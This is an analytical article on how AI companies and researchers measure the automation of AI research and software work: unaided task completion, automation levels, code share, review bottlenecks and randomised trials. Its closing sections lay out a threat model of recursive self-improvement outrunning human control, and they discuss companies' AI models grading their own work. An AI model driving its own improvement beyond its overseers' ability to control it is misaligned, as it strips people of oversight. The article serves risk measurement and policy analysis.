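The task results are much closer to a measure of unaided completion. They show the share of tasks that agents completed without human intervention, grouped by how long a person would have needed:

| Estimated human time | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2–4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4–8 hours | 13% | 35% |

The rate also varies by type of work. Between August 1 and October 18, it was 79% for monitoring training runs for problems and 25% for writing inference and serving code, which runs finished models for users. The difference may be partly because serving code has to be fast as well as correct and has to fit into a large existing system.

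For the September report, an AI agent classified whether other agents had succeeded at the tasks researchers gave them. OpenAI excluded tasks whose outcome was uncertain. Suppose a researcher asks an agent to find out why a test program crashes. If the program later runs with the agent's fix, the classifying agent has evidence of success, but it may not have enough evidence to judge if the researcher drops the problem and starts on something else.

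Such exclusions can raise or lower the reported success rate. If 60 of 100 tasks have a clear outcome and 30 of those succeed, the reported rate is 50%. The true rate is 40% if ten of the 40 unclear tasks succeeded, and 60% if 30 of them did. OpenAI also omitted points with fewer than 50 sessions or 50 users from its chart of success over time.

The September success rates included tasks that people had helped with. Over the previous six months, people had intervened at least once in more than half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks. The November figures count only successes without intervention, and OpenAI used an updated method to compare March with October. The two months in the table can therefore be compared with each other, but not with the September results.

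OpenAI warns that researchers may have changed which tasks they assign to agents, so the rise may not be due to better agents alone. Its results by type of work show how large this effect could be. If a fifth of the delegated tasks were monitoring and the rest were serving code, the combined success rate would be 36%. If three fifths were monitoring, it would be 57% with no change in the agents. The real mix is more varied, but monitoring was among the categories where agent use grew notably between January and August. Researchers may also have started to assign harder tasks of the same length, which would hide progress. Both rates at least doubled, which supports a real improvement, but the figures don't show how much of the rise comes from better agents.

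Success falls more slowly with task length than the half-life model predicts. In that model, doubling the length squares the success rate, so a 46% rate on two-to-four-hour tasks implies about 21% on tasks twice as long, but OpenAI found 35%. Researchers probably choose their long tasks carefully, but even if they didn't, a mixture of easy and hard tasks would make success fall more slowly than the model predicts.

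The 46% is also a share of the work that researchers delegated, according to the first line of The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026). If researchers have 100 tasks of that length and delegate 30, agents finish about 14 of the 100 alone. If they delegate 80, agents finish about 37.

Some of the remaining tasks may have succeeded after a person stepped in, but the summary of Udinmwen (2026), in *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks*, converts the 25% for serving code into a 75% failure rate. If half of all successes needed help, an unaided success rate of 25% would mean that agents and people together completed 50% of the tasks.

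This distinction also explains how OpenAI could say in September that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern". It defines this as a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition allows for help and sets no success rate, so OpenAI could have met it even though agents finished only 35% of four-to-eight-hour tasks without help a month later.

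### Epoch AI's list of research tasks

A success rate on delegated tasks can't show which parts of research people keep for themselves, which requires a list of all the work. In *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (March 2026), Chan, Padarath and colleagues argued that the existing data came mainly from benchmarks, which may not reflect how far AI has automated real research and development (R&D). They proposed other measures.

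Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026), published in June, offers a list. Its model is O\*NET, whose occupational tasks are too broad for this purpose. One task listed for computer scientists is to analyse problems and develop solutions "involving computer hardware and software", which describes nearly everything they do. Epoch AI instead divides the work of a leading AI company into six phases:

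- Decide what to work on, what to continue and where to put resources.
- Design research ideas and engineering specifications.
- Build code and datasets.
- Run training, tests and the systems that serve models.
- Analyse experiments, models and other people's work.
- Communicate findings, feedback and decisions.

These phases contain more than sixty tasks. Epoch AI split a task whenever its parts might be automated at very different times. It was especially careful with tasks that depend on research taste, such as deciding whether to scale up a training method, because people disagree about how soon AI will be able to do them.

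Each task then gets an automation level from 0 to 5, which Anthropic writes as AL0 to AL5. The examples in the table are invented, and apply the scale to one task, keeping a training run healthy:

| Level | What AI does | Example |
|---|---|---|
| AL0: not used | Nothing | A researcher watches the charts and restarts the run after a fault |
| AL1: marginal | Occasional lookups or polishing | The researcher asks a chatbot what an error message means |
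| AL2: assists | Speeds up parts of the task, while a person drives and reviews everything | An agent writes a program that plots warning signs, and the researcher checks it and watches the plots |
| AL3: collaborates | Large chunks, under close direction | The agent tests the causes that the researcher suspects, and the researcher picks the repair |
| AL4: leads | Most of the task from a general request, while a person supervises, corrects and approves | Asked to keep the run healthy, the agent finds and repairs faults, and the researcher approves the repairs and sometimes overrules it |
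| AL5: autonomous | The whole task, with little or no human involvement | The agent looks after the run until it ends |

A task at AL4 may still need corrections, so AI may lead a task without completing it unaided. A level describes how people and AI usually divide a kind of task, not how often individual attempts succeed.

Epoch AI calls its own ratings "quite subjective". It also expects the list to need changes, because new tasks will appear and AI systems may make some old ones unnecessary. For example, future systems might not need to write memos summarising their findings if they can share results with each other another way.

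OpenAI used the taxonomy to sort the tokens its researchers' agents generate. In January, most tokens went to research and infrastructure code. By August, every category had grown, with notable increases in technical help and monitoring, but high-level planning still made up a minimal share. This is consistent with OpenAI's statement that people still set research priorities, but it is weak evidence because planning produces little text whether a person or an agent does it. An agent could choose the direction of a whole project in one paragraph and then generate millions of tokens carrying it out.

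### Anthropic's R&D automation index

Anthropic used Epoch AI's levels to grade its own work. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, published on September 17, also covers the oversight of agents and the use of computing power. IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes how the company built the index:

1. It sampled about 15,000 model-development tasks from July's internal work records, Slack messages and other documents.
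2. It organised them into a tree of 542 nodes, from broad areas of work down to 378 categories at the finest level.
3. Claude investigated how staff carry out each kind of work and how much AI contributes.
4. A separate Claude judge assigned an automation level.

In August 2026, Claude led about 26% of Anthropic's AI R&D work, up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% was at AL3 or above, and none was at AL5.

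So at least 64% of the work was at AL3, where people still make the decisions and put the pieces together. If we treat the levels as ordinary numbers, which is only roughly right, the average was between about 3.0 and 3.3, which makes Claude's typical role at Anthropic that of a collaborator rather than a leader.

The jump from under 1% to 26% may look more sudden than the underlying change. If people gradually give Claude more freedom on many similar tasks, the index barely moves until those tasks cross the line between AL3 and AL4, and then it moves a lot. The same could happen between AL4 and AL5, and an index that shows no work at AL5 doesn't show how much work is close to that level.

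The meaning of "26% of the work" also depends on how the categories are weighted. Suppose a company has 100 kinds of task and AI leads 26 of them. If those 26 take up a tenth of the staff's hours, AI leads 26% of the kinds of task but only 10% of the working time. Automation can widen this gap. When an agent makes a task easier, people may request it more often but spend less time on it, so its share of requests rises while its share of hours falls.

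A sample from written records is biased toward work that leaves a record. Monitoring a training run produces messages and logs, but a researcher who abandons an idea after thinking about it on the way home may leave no record. The index may therefore miss some of the work that AI does least.

According to Wheatley (2026), in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, Anthropic is concerned that AI could move from collaborating to leading by making more of the important decisions, such as the direction of research. A single percentage can't show whether that has happened, because leading 26% of the work could mean looking after training runs and repairing test programs, or it could include choosing which experiments to run. Separate results for each of Epoch AI's six phases, particularly "Decide", would be more informative than the total.

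### Beside the share of code

The index is far below the code share that Anthropic reported for May, more than 80% of merged lines. The table sets the two figures beside OpenAI's result for two-to-four-hour tasks:

| | Anthropic's code share | Anthropic's index | OpenAI's task results |
|---|---|---|---|
| Figure | More than 80% | 26% | 46% |
| Date | May 2026 | August 2026 | October 2026 |
| Total | Lines merged to production | AI R&D work | 2–4-hour tasks given to agents |
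| What AI has to do | Write the line | Complete most of the task under supervision | Complete the task without intervention |
| Basis for the judgement | Records of where code came from | Claude's assessment of documents | OpenAI's estimate |

The three-month difference in dates probably makes the gap between Anthropic's figures look too small. The index rose from under 1% in February to 26% in August, so its May value was probably in between.

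Most of the gap arises because the two figures measure different things. A line counts towards Claude's code share whether Claude led the task or followed close instructions. Suppose ten kinds of task take equal time, and six produce code. Claude writes 90% of the lines in each of those six but leads only two of them, and none of the other four. Its code share is then 90%, although it leads 20% of the work.

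The gap between 80% and 26% doesn't mean that people had to correct Claude on 54% of the work. Some of the remaining work involves no code, and at AL3 people may be directing the work without finding any errors. The gap also doesn't show that people kept most of the non-coding work for themselves. Anthropic could find out whether they did by comparing its code share with the index for the "Build" phase alone in the same month.

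A high share of AI-written code is poor evidence that AI is leading the research. Ryan Greenblatt estimated that AI wrote about half of Anthropic's merged lines in October 2025. Four months later, according to the index, Claude led less than 1% of the work. Greenblatt's figure was an informed guess, but the gap would still be very wide even if he was far off.

OpenAI's 46% and Anthropic's 26% measure different things, so the higher figure doesn't show that OpenAI is ahead. OpenAI's rule is stricter, because any intervention disqualifies a task, but its total includes only the work researchers chose to delegate. Anthropic allows supervision and correction, but its total is meant to include all the work.

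### Companies grading their own models

One copy of Claude gathers the evidence for Anthropic's index, and another judges it. This should stop a single run from approving its own account, but both copies may miss the same things. They also depend on what people wrote down. If a researcher rewrites half of an agent's analysis without recording it, the agent may appear to have led the task.

A modest bias in how the judge separates AL3 from AL4 could change the index substantially. Suppose the judge wrongly promotes one in five AL3 tasks to AL4 and makes no other mistakes. If 90% of the work is at these two levels, an index of 26% would mean that Claude led only 10% of the work. If the judge wrongly promoted one in ten instead, the true figure would be about 19%.

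The same bias is less likely to explain the rise. A judge that rated one in five AL3 tasks too high would have reported more than 1% in February, unless very little work had reached AL3 by then. The trend's direction is therefore more reliable than the level, if Anthropic's records and judge worked the same way for both months.

An outside evaluator could check Claude's ratings with fairly little effort by drawing a few hundred tasks at random, asking the people involved who had made the decisions and what they had redone, and comparing their answers with the ratings. People's memories are imperfect too, but their mistakes would probably differ from Claude's.

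Anthropic calls the index a prototype and says comparisons between companies would need common methods and independent verification. It plans to have evaluators from several organisations monitor measures like these, with access similar to that of its internal risk-assessment teams.

In a related assessment, METR concluded that Anthropic is developing AI about twice as fast as a year ago, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (2026). This supports the view that something large has changed, but it doesn't confirm the 26%. If AI did 26% of a fixed amount of work instantly and the rest took as long as before, the company would be only 35% faster. A doubling would also need gains on the work where Claude collaborates, or more staff and computing power.

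Readers can't check much of the evidence behind METR's conclusion either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other AI developers. METR could still freely publish its main conclusions about risk and say whether they depended on redacted material. METR adds that much of the redacted material had several plausible interpretations, which left both its own researchers and Anthropic's uncertain. The assessment is therefore more valuable than Anthropic's word alone, but less valuable than evidence other researchers could reanalyse.

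OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors, including METR, on November 16. Mowshowitz (*OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, 2026) welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of OpenAI chief executive Sam Altman's pledge to give evaluators the same access as employees.

Both companies have mixed incentives. High figures help promote their products but also draw attention to the dangers of AI that builds its own successors. *OpenAI details how AI is accelerating its own work* (Kahn, 2026) reports that OpenAI's chief scientist published a warning about those dangers alongside the September figures and called for mandatory safety rules. It is hard to say whether these incentives would raise or lower the reported figures.

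For now, the companies decide what to release. *When AI Builds AI*, from CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, describes the evidence on AI R&D automation as almost entirely dependent on "patchy, voluntary releases". OpenAI says the law should require it and other companies to track their progress publicly. Such a law would also have to define the measures. Otherwise, one company could report the tasks its agents finished alone and another the tasks its agents led, and both could call the result AI's share of research.

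## From AI-written code to shipped software

Before anyone can use new code, a developer submits it as a pull request, a colleague reviews it, someone merges it, and the team releases a new version, which may later need repairs. If one of these stages can't keep up, the extra code waits there, so growth in AI-written code may not lead to similar growth in finished software.

### From lines to releases

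*Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* (Demirer, Musolff and Yang, 2026) measures how developers' output changed at each stage from writing code to shipping software when they adopted AI tools. The study combines the public GitHub records of more than 100,000 developers with Microsoft's data on Copilot use. It covers autocomplete in 2022 and two kinds of agent in 2025: interactive agents, which edit code while the developer watches, and background agents, which work on a task alone and return a pull request.

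Developers weren't randomly assigned the tools, and they may take up a new tool just as they are getting busy, so Demirer and colleagues paired each adopter with a similarly active developer who had opened a pull request on the same date a year earlier. They chose the earlier year because people who seem not to use AI today may be using it privately. They also tested the method on two products without AI. Subscribing to GitHub Pro had no lasting effect on the number of commits, while taking up Docker, a tool for packaging software, came with a 23% rise, compared with 109% for interactive agents.

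The table shows the estimated increases 21 to 30 weeks after adoption:

| Weekly output | Autocomplete | Interactive agents | Background agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lines changed | 228% | 741% | 658% |
| Files changed | 51% | 187% | 52% |
| Commits | 36% | 109% | 34% |
| Pull requests | 11% | 65% | 72% |
| Projects worked on | 14% | 26% | 14% |
| Releases | 10% | 20% | Not estimated |

Adding the effects together, a developer who adopts all three tools changes 17.3 times as many lines, makes 2.8 times as many commits and publishes 1.3 times as many releases. (Background agents can't publish a release themselves, so they add nothing to the last figure.)

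Some of the drop from lines to commits probably reflects wordier code rather than lost work. But wordier code can't explain the drop from commits to releases, and the average commit did not get smaller.

The percentages are averages across developers, so an occasional contributor counts as much as a full-time programmer. If one person goes from 1 commit a week to 2 and another from 100 to 110, the average gain is 55%, but their combined output rises by 11%. With interactive agents, the least active quarter of developers increased their commits by 217% and the most active quarter by 62%. The release figure was 29% for developers who adopted Claude Code, but close to zero for those who adopted Codex or GitHub's interactive agent.

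A release doesn't guarantee users either. Before agents spread, between 30,000 and 50,000 new iPhone and iPad apps came out each month. In April 2026, about 100,000 did. Yet the total number of ratings that each month's new apps received in their first three months stayed roughly flat, and the share of new apps with fewer than ten ratings after three months rose from about 79% to 86%. Total use of new software didn't rise on the Android or Chrome stores either. The new apps may be worse, or people may not have found them yet.

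### Why unlimited code would add little

Demirer and colleagues explain the decline with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before it with human effort. If the previous stage's output grows by a factor A and human effort stays the same, then:

growth at the next stage = (θA^ρ + 1 − θ)^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Here θ is how strongly a stage responds to a small increase in its input, and σ is how easily that input can replace human effort. If σ is zero, the input and human effort have to be combined in fixed proportions, like cars and drivers. The values that best fit the autocomplete results are θ = 0.75 and σ = 0.25, which makes ρ equal to −3.

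Autocomplete multiplied lines of code by 3.28. For that increase, the formula gives 1.54 times as many files and, applied to each later stage in turn, 1.09 times as many releases, close to the observed 1.10. Even with unlimited lines, it would give only 1.59 times as many files and 1.095 times as many releases, so in this model tripling the code already achieves nearly all the gain possible from writing code faster.

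Interactive agents raised releases by 20%, about twice that ceiling. This fits the model only if the agents also help with later stages, for example by summarising changes for a reviewer. In that case, which stages a tool helps with would matter more than how much it speeds up writing code.

The model is simplified, with two parameters fitted to five numbers, and Demirer and colleagues call the evidence for it suggestive. It also assumes that people don't spend more of their time reviewing and releasing code when there is a glut of it, though many teams surely would.

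### Review inside companies

Public GitHub projects don't include most commercial software. Chen and Stratton studied commercial software using data from Jellyfish, a company that sells tools for tracking engineering teams. The data cover about 300 million work events from January 2021 to March 2026, including code changes, assigned tasks and meetings.

The 718 firms adopted AI tools at different times, so Chen and Stratton could compare firms that had adopted them with firms that hadn't yet. The comparison works if both groups would have developed similarly without the tools. They find this plausible because security checks, legal approval and pilot projects delay some firms more than others for reasons that have little to do with their growth.

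After firms adopted agents, lines of code rose by 30%, commits by 20% and pull requests by 23%. These effects are much smaller than those on GitHub, partly because they are averages across everyone at a firm, including people who rarely use the tools.

To measure finished work, Chen and Stratton counted resolved issues and completed "epics" in the task-tracking program Jira. A team resolves an issue once the code is in use, and an epic is a whole feature or project. Both counts rose slightly, but the increases weren't statistically significant. The data rule out an increase of more than 12%, but not a smaller one. Teams might have done more work without resolving more issues if the issues were larger, but when Chen and Stratton used machine learning to predict how long each issue would take an engineer, the average didn't change.

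The extra code seems to have been delayed in review. After firms adopted agents, reviews took longer and drew more comments, and a larger share of changes needed revision. Reviewers may have had too much to read, or the code may have been worse. Hiring more reviewers would solve only the first problem.

*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed a single software company whose chief technology officer set a target in June 2025 of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. The company reached it in the tenth month. Output barely changed when the target was announced. A developer's output rose by about 12% when they started using AI and kept growing as they used it more. The pull requests also got larger, so developers hadn't reached the target by splitting up their work. But the number of reviews per reviewer doubled. Merged pull requests are an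 intermediate step between writing code and shipping software, and the study uses them only as a proxy for productivity.

The *AI Engineering Report 2026* (2026) from Faros, which sells software for tracking engineering work, reports that completed epics per developer rose by 66% across 22,000 developers. That is hard to reconcile with Chen and Stratton's limit of 12%. Output can rise for many reasons besides AI, and Chen and Stratton better separate these from AI's effect by comparing adopters with firms that had not yet adopted it. The two sources agree about review, with Faros reporting a fivefold increase in the median review time. Faros also reports that 31% more pull requests merged without any review, so some teams may be reducing the backlog by merging code unreviewed.

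### One dataset, three merge rates

Much of the research on agents' pull requests uses AIDev, a public dataset of more than 900,000 such requests. The data ends in the summer of 2025, so it describes agents that are now well over a year old.

Even within this dataset, the merge rate depends on what researchers leave out. The counts in *Where Do AI Coding Agents Fail?* (2026) add up to 24,014 merged pull requests out of 33,596, or 71%. *Code Change Characteristics and Description Alignment* (2026) excludes pull requests that were still open and gets 76.8% for agents, compared with 82.8% for people. Peralta and colleagues started from projects with at least 500 stars, GitHub's equivalent of likes, where 6,774 of the agents' 11,048 closed pull requests were merged, or 61%.

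The differences between agents are larger still. Codex had a merge rate of 82.6% and Copilot 43.0%. Codex also supplied almost two thirds of the pull requests, and excluding it lowers the overall merge rate from 71% to 51%.

This doesn't mean that Codex was twice as good, because the two tools expose their failures differently. Copilot's agent opens a draft pull request when it starts work, so its failures are on the public record. People using Codex usually saw the result in OpenAI's own interface first and could discard it without opening a pull request. Merge rates also varied with the type of work. Changes to documentation and build settings merged easily, while bug fixes merged 64% of the time and performance improvements 55%.

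### Merged, but not without correction

A merge shows that a project accepted the code, but not who finished it. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues checked who had written each commit in 3,940 merged pull requests from Copilot, Devin, Cursor and Claude Code. On average, the agents had written 78.8% of the commits in a pull request, but only 54.1% of the pull requests contained no commits from anyone else. (Codex doesn't sign its commits, so they could not include it.)

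If 51% of these agents' pull requests are merged and 54% of merged ones are entirely the agent's work, about 28% of the pull requests they open are merged with no code from people. This figure is rough because the two percentages come from different selections of projects. It is too low if developers committed some of the agents' work under their own names, which Takerngsaksiri and colleagues think is likely.

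It overestimates unaided completion, because reviewers also correct agents through comments. In Stephen Toub's .NET figures, only about 12% of the agent's merged pull requests had no human comment.

A lack of comments doesn't prove the work is good either. Takerngsaksiri and colleagues cite a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests have no recorded human review. Some of those changes may have been trivial, and someone may have reviewed others without recording it. But when METR had maintainers review patches that had passed automatic tests, the maintainers would have rejected about half.

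Corrections can also come after the merge, though reverts and confirmed repairs are both rare. Half of the repairs that Takerngsaksiri and colleagues found within 30 days came in the first week. The agent that made the original change opened 69.6% of the repairs, and people opened 27.4%, but these records don't show who noticed the fault and asked for the repair.

Code that runs into trouble before a merge seems more likely to need repair afterwards. Within the same project, a merge with ten times as many commits had 6.1 times the odds of needing a confirmed repair.

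### How long agents' code lasts

*Will It Survive?* (2026) compared how long agent and human code lasts, using about 649,000 lines from merged pull requests in the AIDev dataset. By the end of 2025, people or agents had changed or deleted 28.0% of the agents' lines and 34.5% of the human lines, with every pull request counting equally. If agents produced a lot of code that people soon had to replace, the agents' percentage should be the higher one.

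Other studies have found that agents' code lasts about as long as human code, or not as long. *Revisiting the Survival of Agent-Attributed Code*, a follow-up by the same team, shows how much the result depends on which files are included and how lines are weighted. More than a third of the human lines were in folders for third-party or automatically generated code, compared with under 4% of the agents' lines. Projects replace such files wholesale. Including these files and counting every line equally raises the share of human lines that were modified from 30.1% to 50.3%, while the agents' share stays at about 23%.

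The follow-up included 88 versions of the analysis. Code from agents that developers supervise closely, mostly Copilot, lasted longer than human code in more of these versions than chance would explain. There was no reliable difference between human code and code from Devin, which works more independently.

Survival is also an ambiguous sign of quality. Developers change good code to add features, and may leave bad code alone because nobody uses it. The sample is narrow too, because the team kept only established projects with pull requests from both agents and people, which reduced 932,791 agent pull requests to 1,470. The result is evidence that agents' merged code is not disposable in such projects, but it is weak evidence about the rest of GitHub.

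### METR's randomised trials

Counts of code and merges don't measure how much time AI saves. In early 2025, METR ran a trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed tasks from their own projects. METR randomly decided whether they could use AI on each task. Tasks took 19% longer with AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), but the developers thought AI had made them 20% faster. The trial remains a good reason to distrust people's impressions of their own speed, though the AI tools it tested are long out of date.

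METR began a second trial in August 2025 with 57 developers and more than 800 tasks. In a February update, METR (2026) estimated that AI now cut task times by 18% for ten developers from the original trial and by 4% for the new recruits. Neither estimate was statistically significant, and METR considers both unreliable because developers had become unwilling to work without AI.

Some developers refused to take part. Between 30% and 50% of participants said they had held back tasks they didn't want to do without AI. One said they avoided issues that AI could finish in two hours but would take them 20 hours on their own.

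Leaving a few tasks out of a trial can hide most of AI's benefit. Suppose a developer has ten two-hour tasks, and AI saves 10% of the time on eight of them and 90% on the other two. AI saves 26% across all ten, but if the developer holds back the two best cases, the trial will show a saving of only 10%. *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (TFD, 2026) reanalyzed METR's data and found a speed-up of 6% overall but 12% on tasks where developers had expected AI to help a lot. The tasks developers held back would probably have shown larger gains.

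Agents also made it harder to record how long each task took, because developers often worked on something else while an agent ran. Some developers never finished the tasks they had to do without AI.

METR is therefore considering other designs, such as giving everyone the same fixed tasks or running shorter experiments with higher pay. It could also assign each developer to work entirely with AI or entirely without it. This would stop developers from holding back particular tasks, but it would make recruiting those who depend on AI even harder.

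### The effort in OpenAI's Codex repository

Epoch AI instead estimated how long finished work would have taken without AI. It focused on 41 core contributors to the public Codex repository. Three AI models read each merged pull request and estimated how many hours an experienced engineer would need to make the same change by hand. Epoch AI took the middle estimate, divided the hours among the days when the contributor made commits, and added up each person's hours for each day.

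In the second quarter of 2026, 8.2% of contributors' working days contained more than 24 hours of estimated work, which nobody could do by hand in a day. The figure was 2.0% a year earlier, but that was only two of 101 days, so the third quarter of 2025 is a better baseline, at 0.7% of 422 days.

The rise is large, but the 24-hour threshold is less reliable than it looks. For a typical pull request, the highest of the three estimates was 2.5 times the lowest. If the middle estimate is double the true figure, a day estimated at 24 hours of work contains only 12, which is long but possible. Commit dates can also mislead, since an engineer might work on a change for a week and commit it all on Friday.

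Even perfect estimates of how long the work would take by hand would give only an upper limit on the time saved. Suppose an engineer spends an hour getting an agent to build an elaborate dashboard that would take 20 hours by hand. The apparent saving is 19 hours. But without AI, the engineer would have made a simple version in two hours, so the real saving is one hour plus whatever the extra features are worth.

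Cunningham and Whitfill (2026), in *Formal Uplift*, call such jobs "Cadillac tasks". They show that the gain in value lies between the speed-up on the tasks people did before AI, which is lower, and the speed-up on the tasks they choose once they have it, which is higher. Epoch AI's method measures the higher one. For the same reason, METR (2026), whose method Epoch AI adapted, warns that a tenfold time saving doesn't mean people produce ten times as much value.

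METR (2026) also surveyed 349 technical workers, asking about value and speed separately. The median reported gain in value was between 1.4 and 2 times, though METR gives reasons to doubt that the actual gain is that large.

A gain of that size would still be well above what the release figures suggest. Kwa (2026), a METR researcher, argues that the gain at Anthropic was even larger. He calculates from the eightfold rise in merged code there that coding agents alone must have more than doubled researchers' output. This assumes that new lines are as good and as concise as the old ones, which is doubtful given the evidence that agents write longer code. Others at METR disagree with him.

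### Reasons the gap may close

Finished software may take longer to appear than code. In the study by Demirer and colleagues, releases rose gradually after adoption instead of jumping as commits did, and the estimates stop after 30 weeks. Jellyfish suggests it may be too soon to see results inside companies, and that many have used AI mainly for low-risk work such as fixing old bugs.

Release counts also miss some kinds of progress. A team that publishes a version every month can put twice as much into each one without raising its count. And because Demirer and colleagues measured growth relative to each developer's earlier releases, they had to exclude anyone who had published none in the weeks before adoption. That leaves out people who finished their first program because AI made it possible. The surge in new apps suggests there are many such people, even if few of the apps have attracted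 users.

Much of the new code may also be work that nobody would have paid for before, such as a script for one person or a tool for one team. Such code would never show up as a release or an app. It might still be useful, though probably less so than the work people were already willing to do by hand.

The review bottleneck may not last. At the company that He and colleagues studied, automated review covered more pull requests than human review within months of the target. *Reviewing Beyond the Change* (2026) notes that bots already review agents' pull requests more often than they review people's. Companies can also move staff. Interviewed by Eastwood for *AI boosts worker productivity — but does that translate to final outputs?*, Demirer recommends smaller programming teams and more people working on merging, releasing and maintaining software.

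If agents take over most of the reviewing, more of the code they write could reach users. But merge counts would be harder to interpret, because an agent's pull request could merge without a person judging whether the job was done.

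## Which measure tracks delegation and which tracks risk

Delegation means handing over work, so we can measure it by counting finished jobs. The right measure of risk depends on what could go wrong. Finished jobs are the right unit for some dangers, but counts of actions, tokens or running agents give better warning of others.

### Four tests for a measure of delegation

If someone gives an agent a job and then has to take part of it back, they have delegated only the rest. A good measure of delegation should therefore fall when people help the agent more. It should also give a two-day job more weight than a ten-minute one, stay the same when somebody splits a job into pieces, and include the work that people never hand over.

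| Measure | Falls when people help more? | Gives large jobs more weight? | Resists splitting? | Covers work people keep? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code share | Barely: a decisive correction may be one line | No: a hard fix can be shorter than an easy cleanup | Yes: the lines stay the same | Partly: it includes human code, but not planning or review |
| Runtime | No: corrections can make an agent run longer | Partly: large jobs take longer, but so do stuck agents | Mostly: total hours change little, though single runs get shorter | No: it covers only what agents do |
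| Time horizon | Yes: nobody may help during the test | Yes: it measures task length | Yes: METR sets the tasks in advance | No: it covers METR's tasks, not a company's |
| Benchmark score | Yes: nobody may help during the test | No: every item counts the same | Yes: the items are fixed | No: it covers only the chosen items |
| Unaided completion | Yes: one intervention disqualifies a job | Only if human time sets the weights | Only if someone sets the units before work starts | Only if the total includes jobs nobody delegated |
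| Automation level | Partly: an agent can lead a task that people still correct | Only if the weights reflect working time | Partly: redrawing the categories can change the result | Yes, if the list of tasks is complete |

Time horizons and benchmark scores handle human help and task splitting well because researchers control the test. But they measure capability, and would be the same if nobody used the agent for real work. Automation levels are the best starting point for learning what people keep for themselves, though they don't show how many jobs an agent finished.

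Unaided completion can pass all four tests, but only with the right weights, units and total. The result is then the product of two shares, both weighted by human time:

share of all work completed unaided = share of work handed over × share of that work completed unaided

Suppose a team has 1,000 hours of work, measured by how long people would need to do it. It delegates 400 hours' worth to agents, which complete 240 hours' worth unaided. The agents have then done 24% of the team's work (40% delegated × 60% completed). A year later, the team delegates 700 of its 1,000 hours and agents complete 350, or 35% of the work (70% × 50%). The agents' success rate has fallen, perhaps because they now get harder jobs, but they do much more of the team's work. OpenAI's 46% for two-to-four-hour tasks corresponds only to the success rate.

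A company could estimate both shares without tracking everyone. It could draw 200 jobs at random as people request them, estimate their lengths at that point, and check later who finished each one. If the jobs were similar in size and the true share were 24%, the margin of error would be about six percentage points. It would be wider if job sizes varied a lot. Work such as choosing a research direction is harder to measure this way because it rarely begins with a request to sample.

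### Runaway automation of AI research

AI companies are trying to build systems that can develop their own successors with little human help, a process called recursive self-improvement. The worry is that progress could then outrun people's ability to control it. The argument for measuring this risk by completed work has five steps:

1. Better models come from finished research jobs, such as designing an experiment, running it and working out what the result means.
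2. The time of skilled people limits how many of these jobs a company can finish.
3. A job that an agent completes unaided uses none of that time, so the company can finish more jobs by running more agents.
4. The resulting models can complete more kinds of research job unaided.
5. If each round of improvement speeds up the next by enough, progress keeps accelerating until something other than human time limits it.

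The choice of unit matters most in the third step. If an agent writes 95% of the code for every experiment but a researcher has to fix each one, the company still depends on its researchers' hours. Anthropic's own reports suggest that a high code share is a poor measure of this dependence. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) reports that in August, Claude wrote a "large majority" of the company's merged code, yet Anthropic didn't believe that AI had doubled the speed of its research.

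The argument doesn't strictly require agents to complete jobs unaided, because progress can also speed up if each job needs less human time. An agent that reduces a week of a researcher's work to an hour of corrections has completed nothing unaided, but it has removed most of the limit that human time puts on progress. Measuring the human hours needed per finished research job would capture both cases.

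The second step is only partly true, since computing power also limits research. The fifth is the most speculative, because each improvement may be harder to find than the last.

A common objection is that a few tasks AI can't do may hold back everything else. If AI does a fraction a of a fixed amount of work instantly, and the rest takes as long as before, then:

speed-up = 1 ÷ (1 − a)

Automating half the work doubles the speed, and automating 90% makes it ten times as fast. The remaining work limits the speedup, but that limit can be very high. It is lower when every project has to wait for a slow step. If a new model takes four months to develop, including a one-month training run that can't be shortened, automating all the other work makes development at most four times as fast.

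People can also move to work that AI can't do, which would ease a shortage of judgement more than a shortage of computer chips. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that METR's assessment of Anthropic found no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year. A "naive extrapolation" in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts full recursive self-improvement possibly less than a year away.

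But Lorica also notes that much of METR's evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. The evidence is weakest for tasks without clear answers, such as deciding which results to trust, where a bottleneck would be most likely.

The objection also affects how to report completed work. A company whose agents complete 95% of its research might be 20 times as fast or barely faster, depending on the other 5%. Separate figures for each phase of research, along with a list of the tasks people still do, might show which is the case, but an average can't.

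### The thresholds in the companies' safety frameworks

Neither OpenAI's nor Anthropic's safety framework defines this danger by lines of code or tokens. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) took effect in July, and Anthropic (2026) still listed it as the current version on December 2. Its threshold for automated research covers AI that can take over everything a large team of leading researchers does, or speed that work up enormously. Anthropic considers the threshold met in either of two cases:

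- Its models could "fully substitute for our entire set of Research Scientists and Research Engineers" for no more than about five times the cost.
- It observes or expects "double the rate of progress" in overall AI capabilities, and the automation of research is plausibly a substantial cause.

The unit in the first case is the job role. In the second case, the unit is the pace at which models improve, compared with both the pace Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI and the fastest pace it has sustained without such help. The second case also requires that continuing the trend seem likely to bring even greater acceleration.

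Doubling the pace means fitting two years of progress into one. In the policy's example, computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each triple in a baseline year, for a ninefold gain. At double the pace, the year's gain would be 81-fold. Under the policy, this differs from doubling researchers' productivity, because twice the input doesn't necessarily produce twice the progress.

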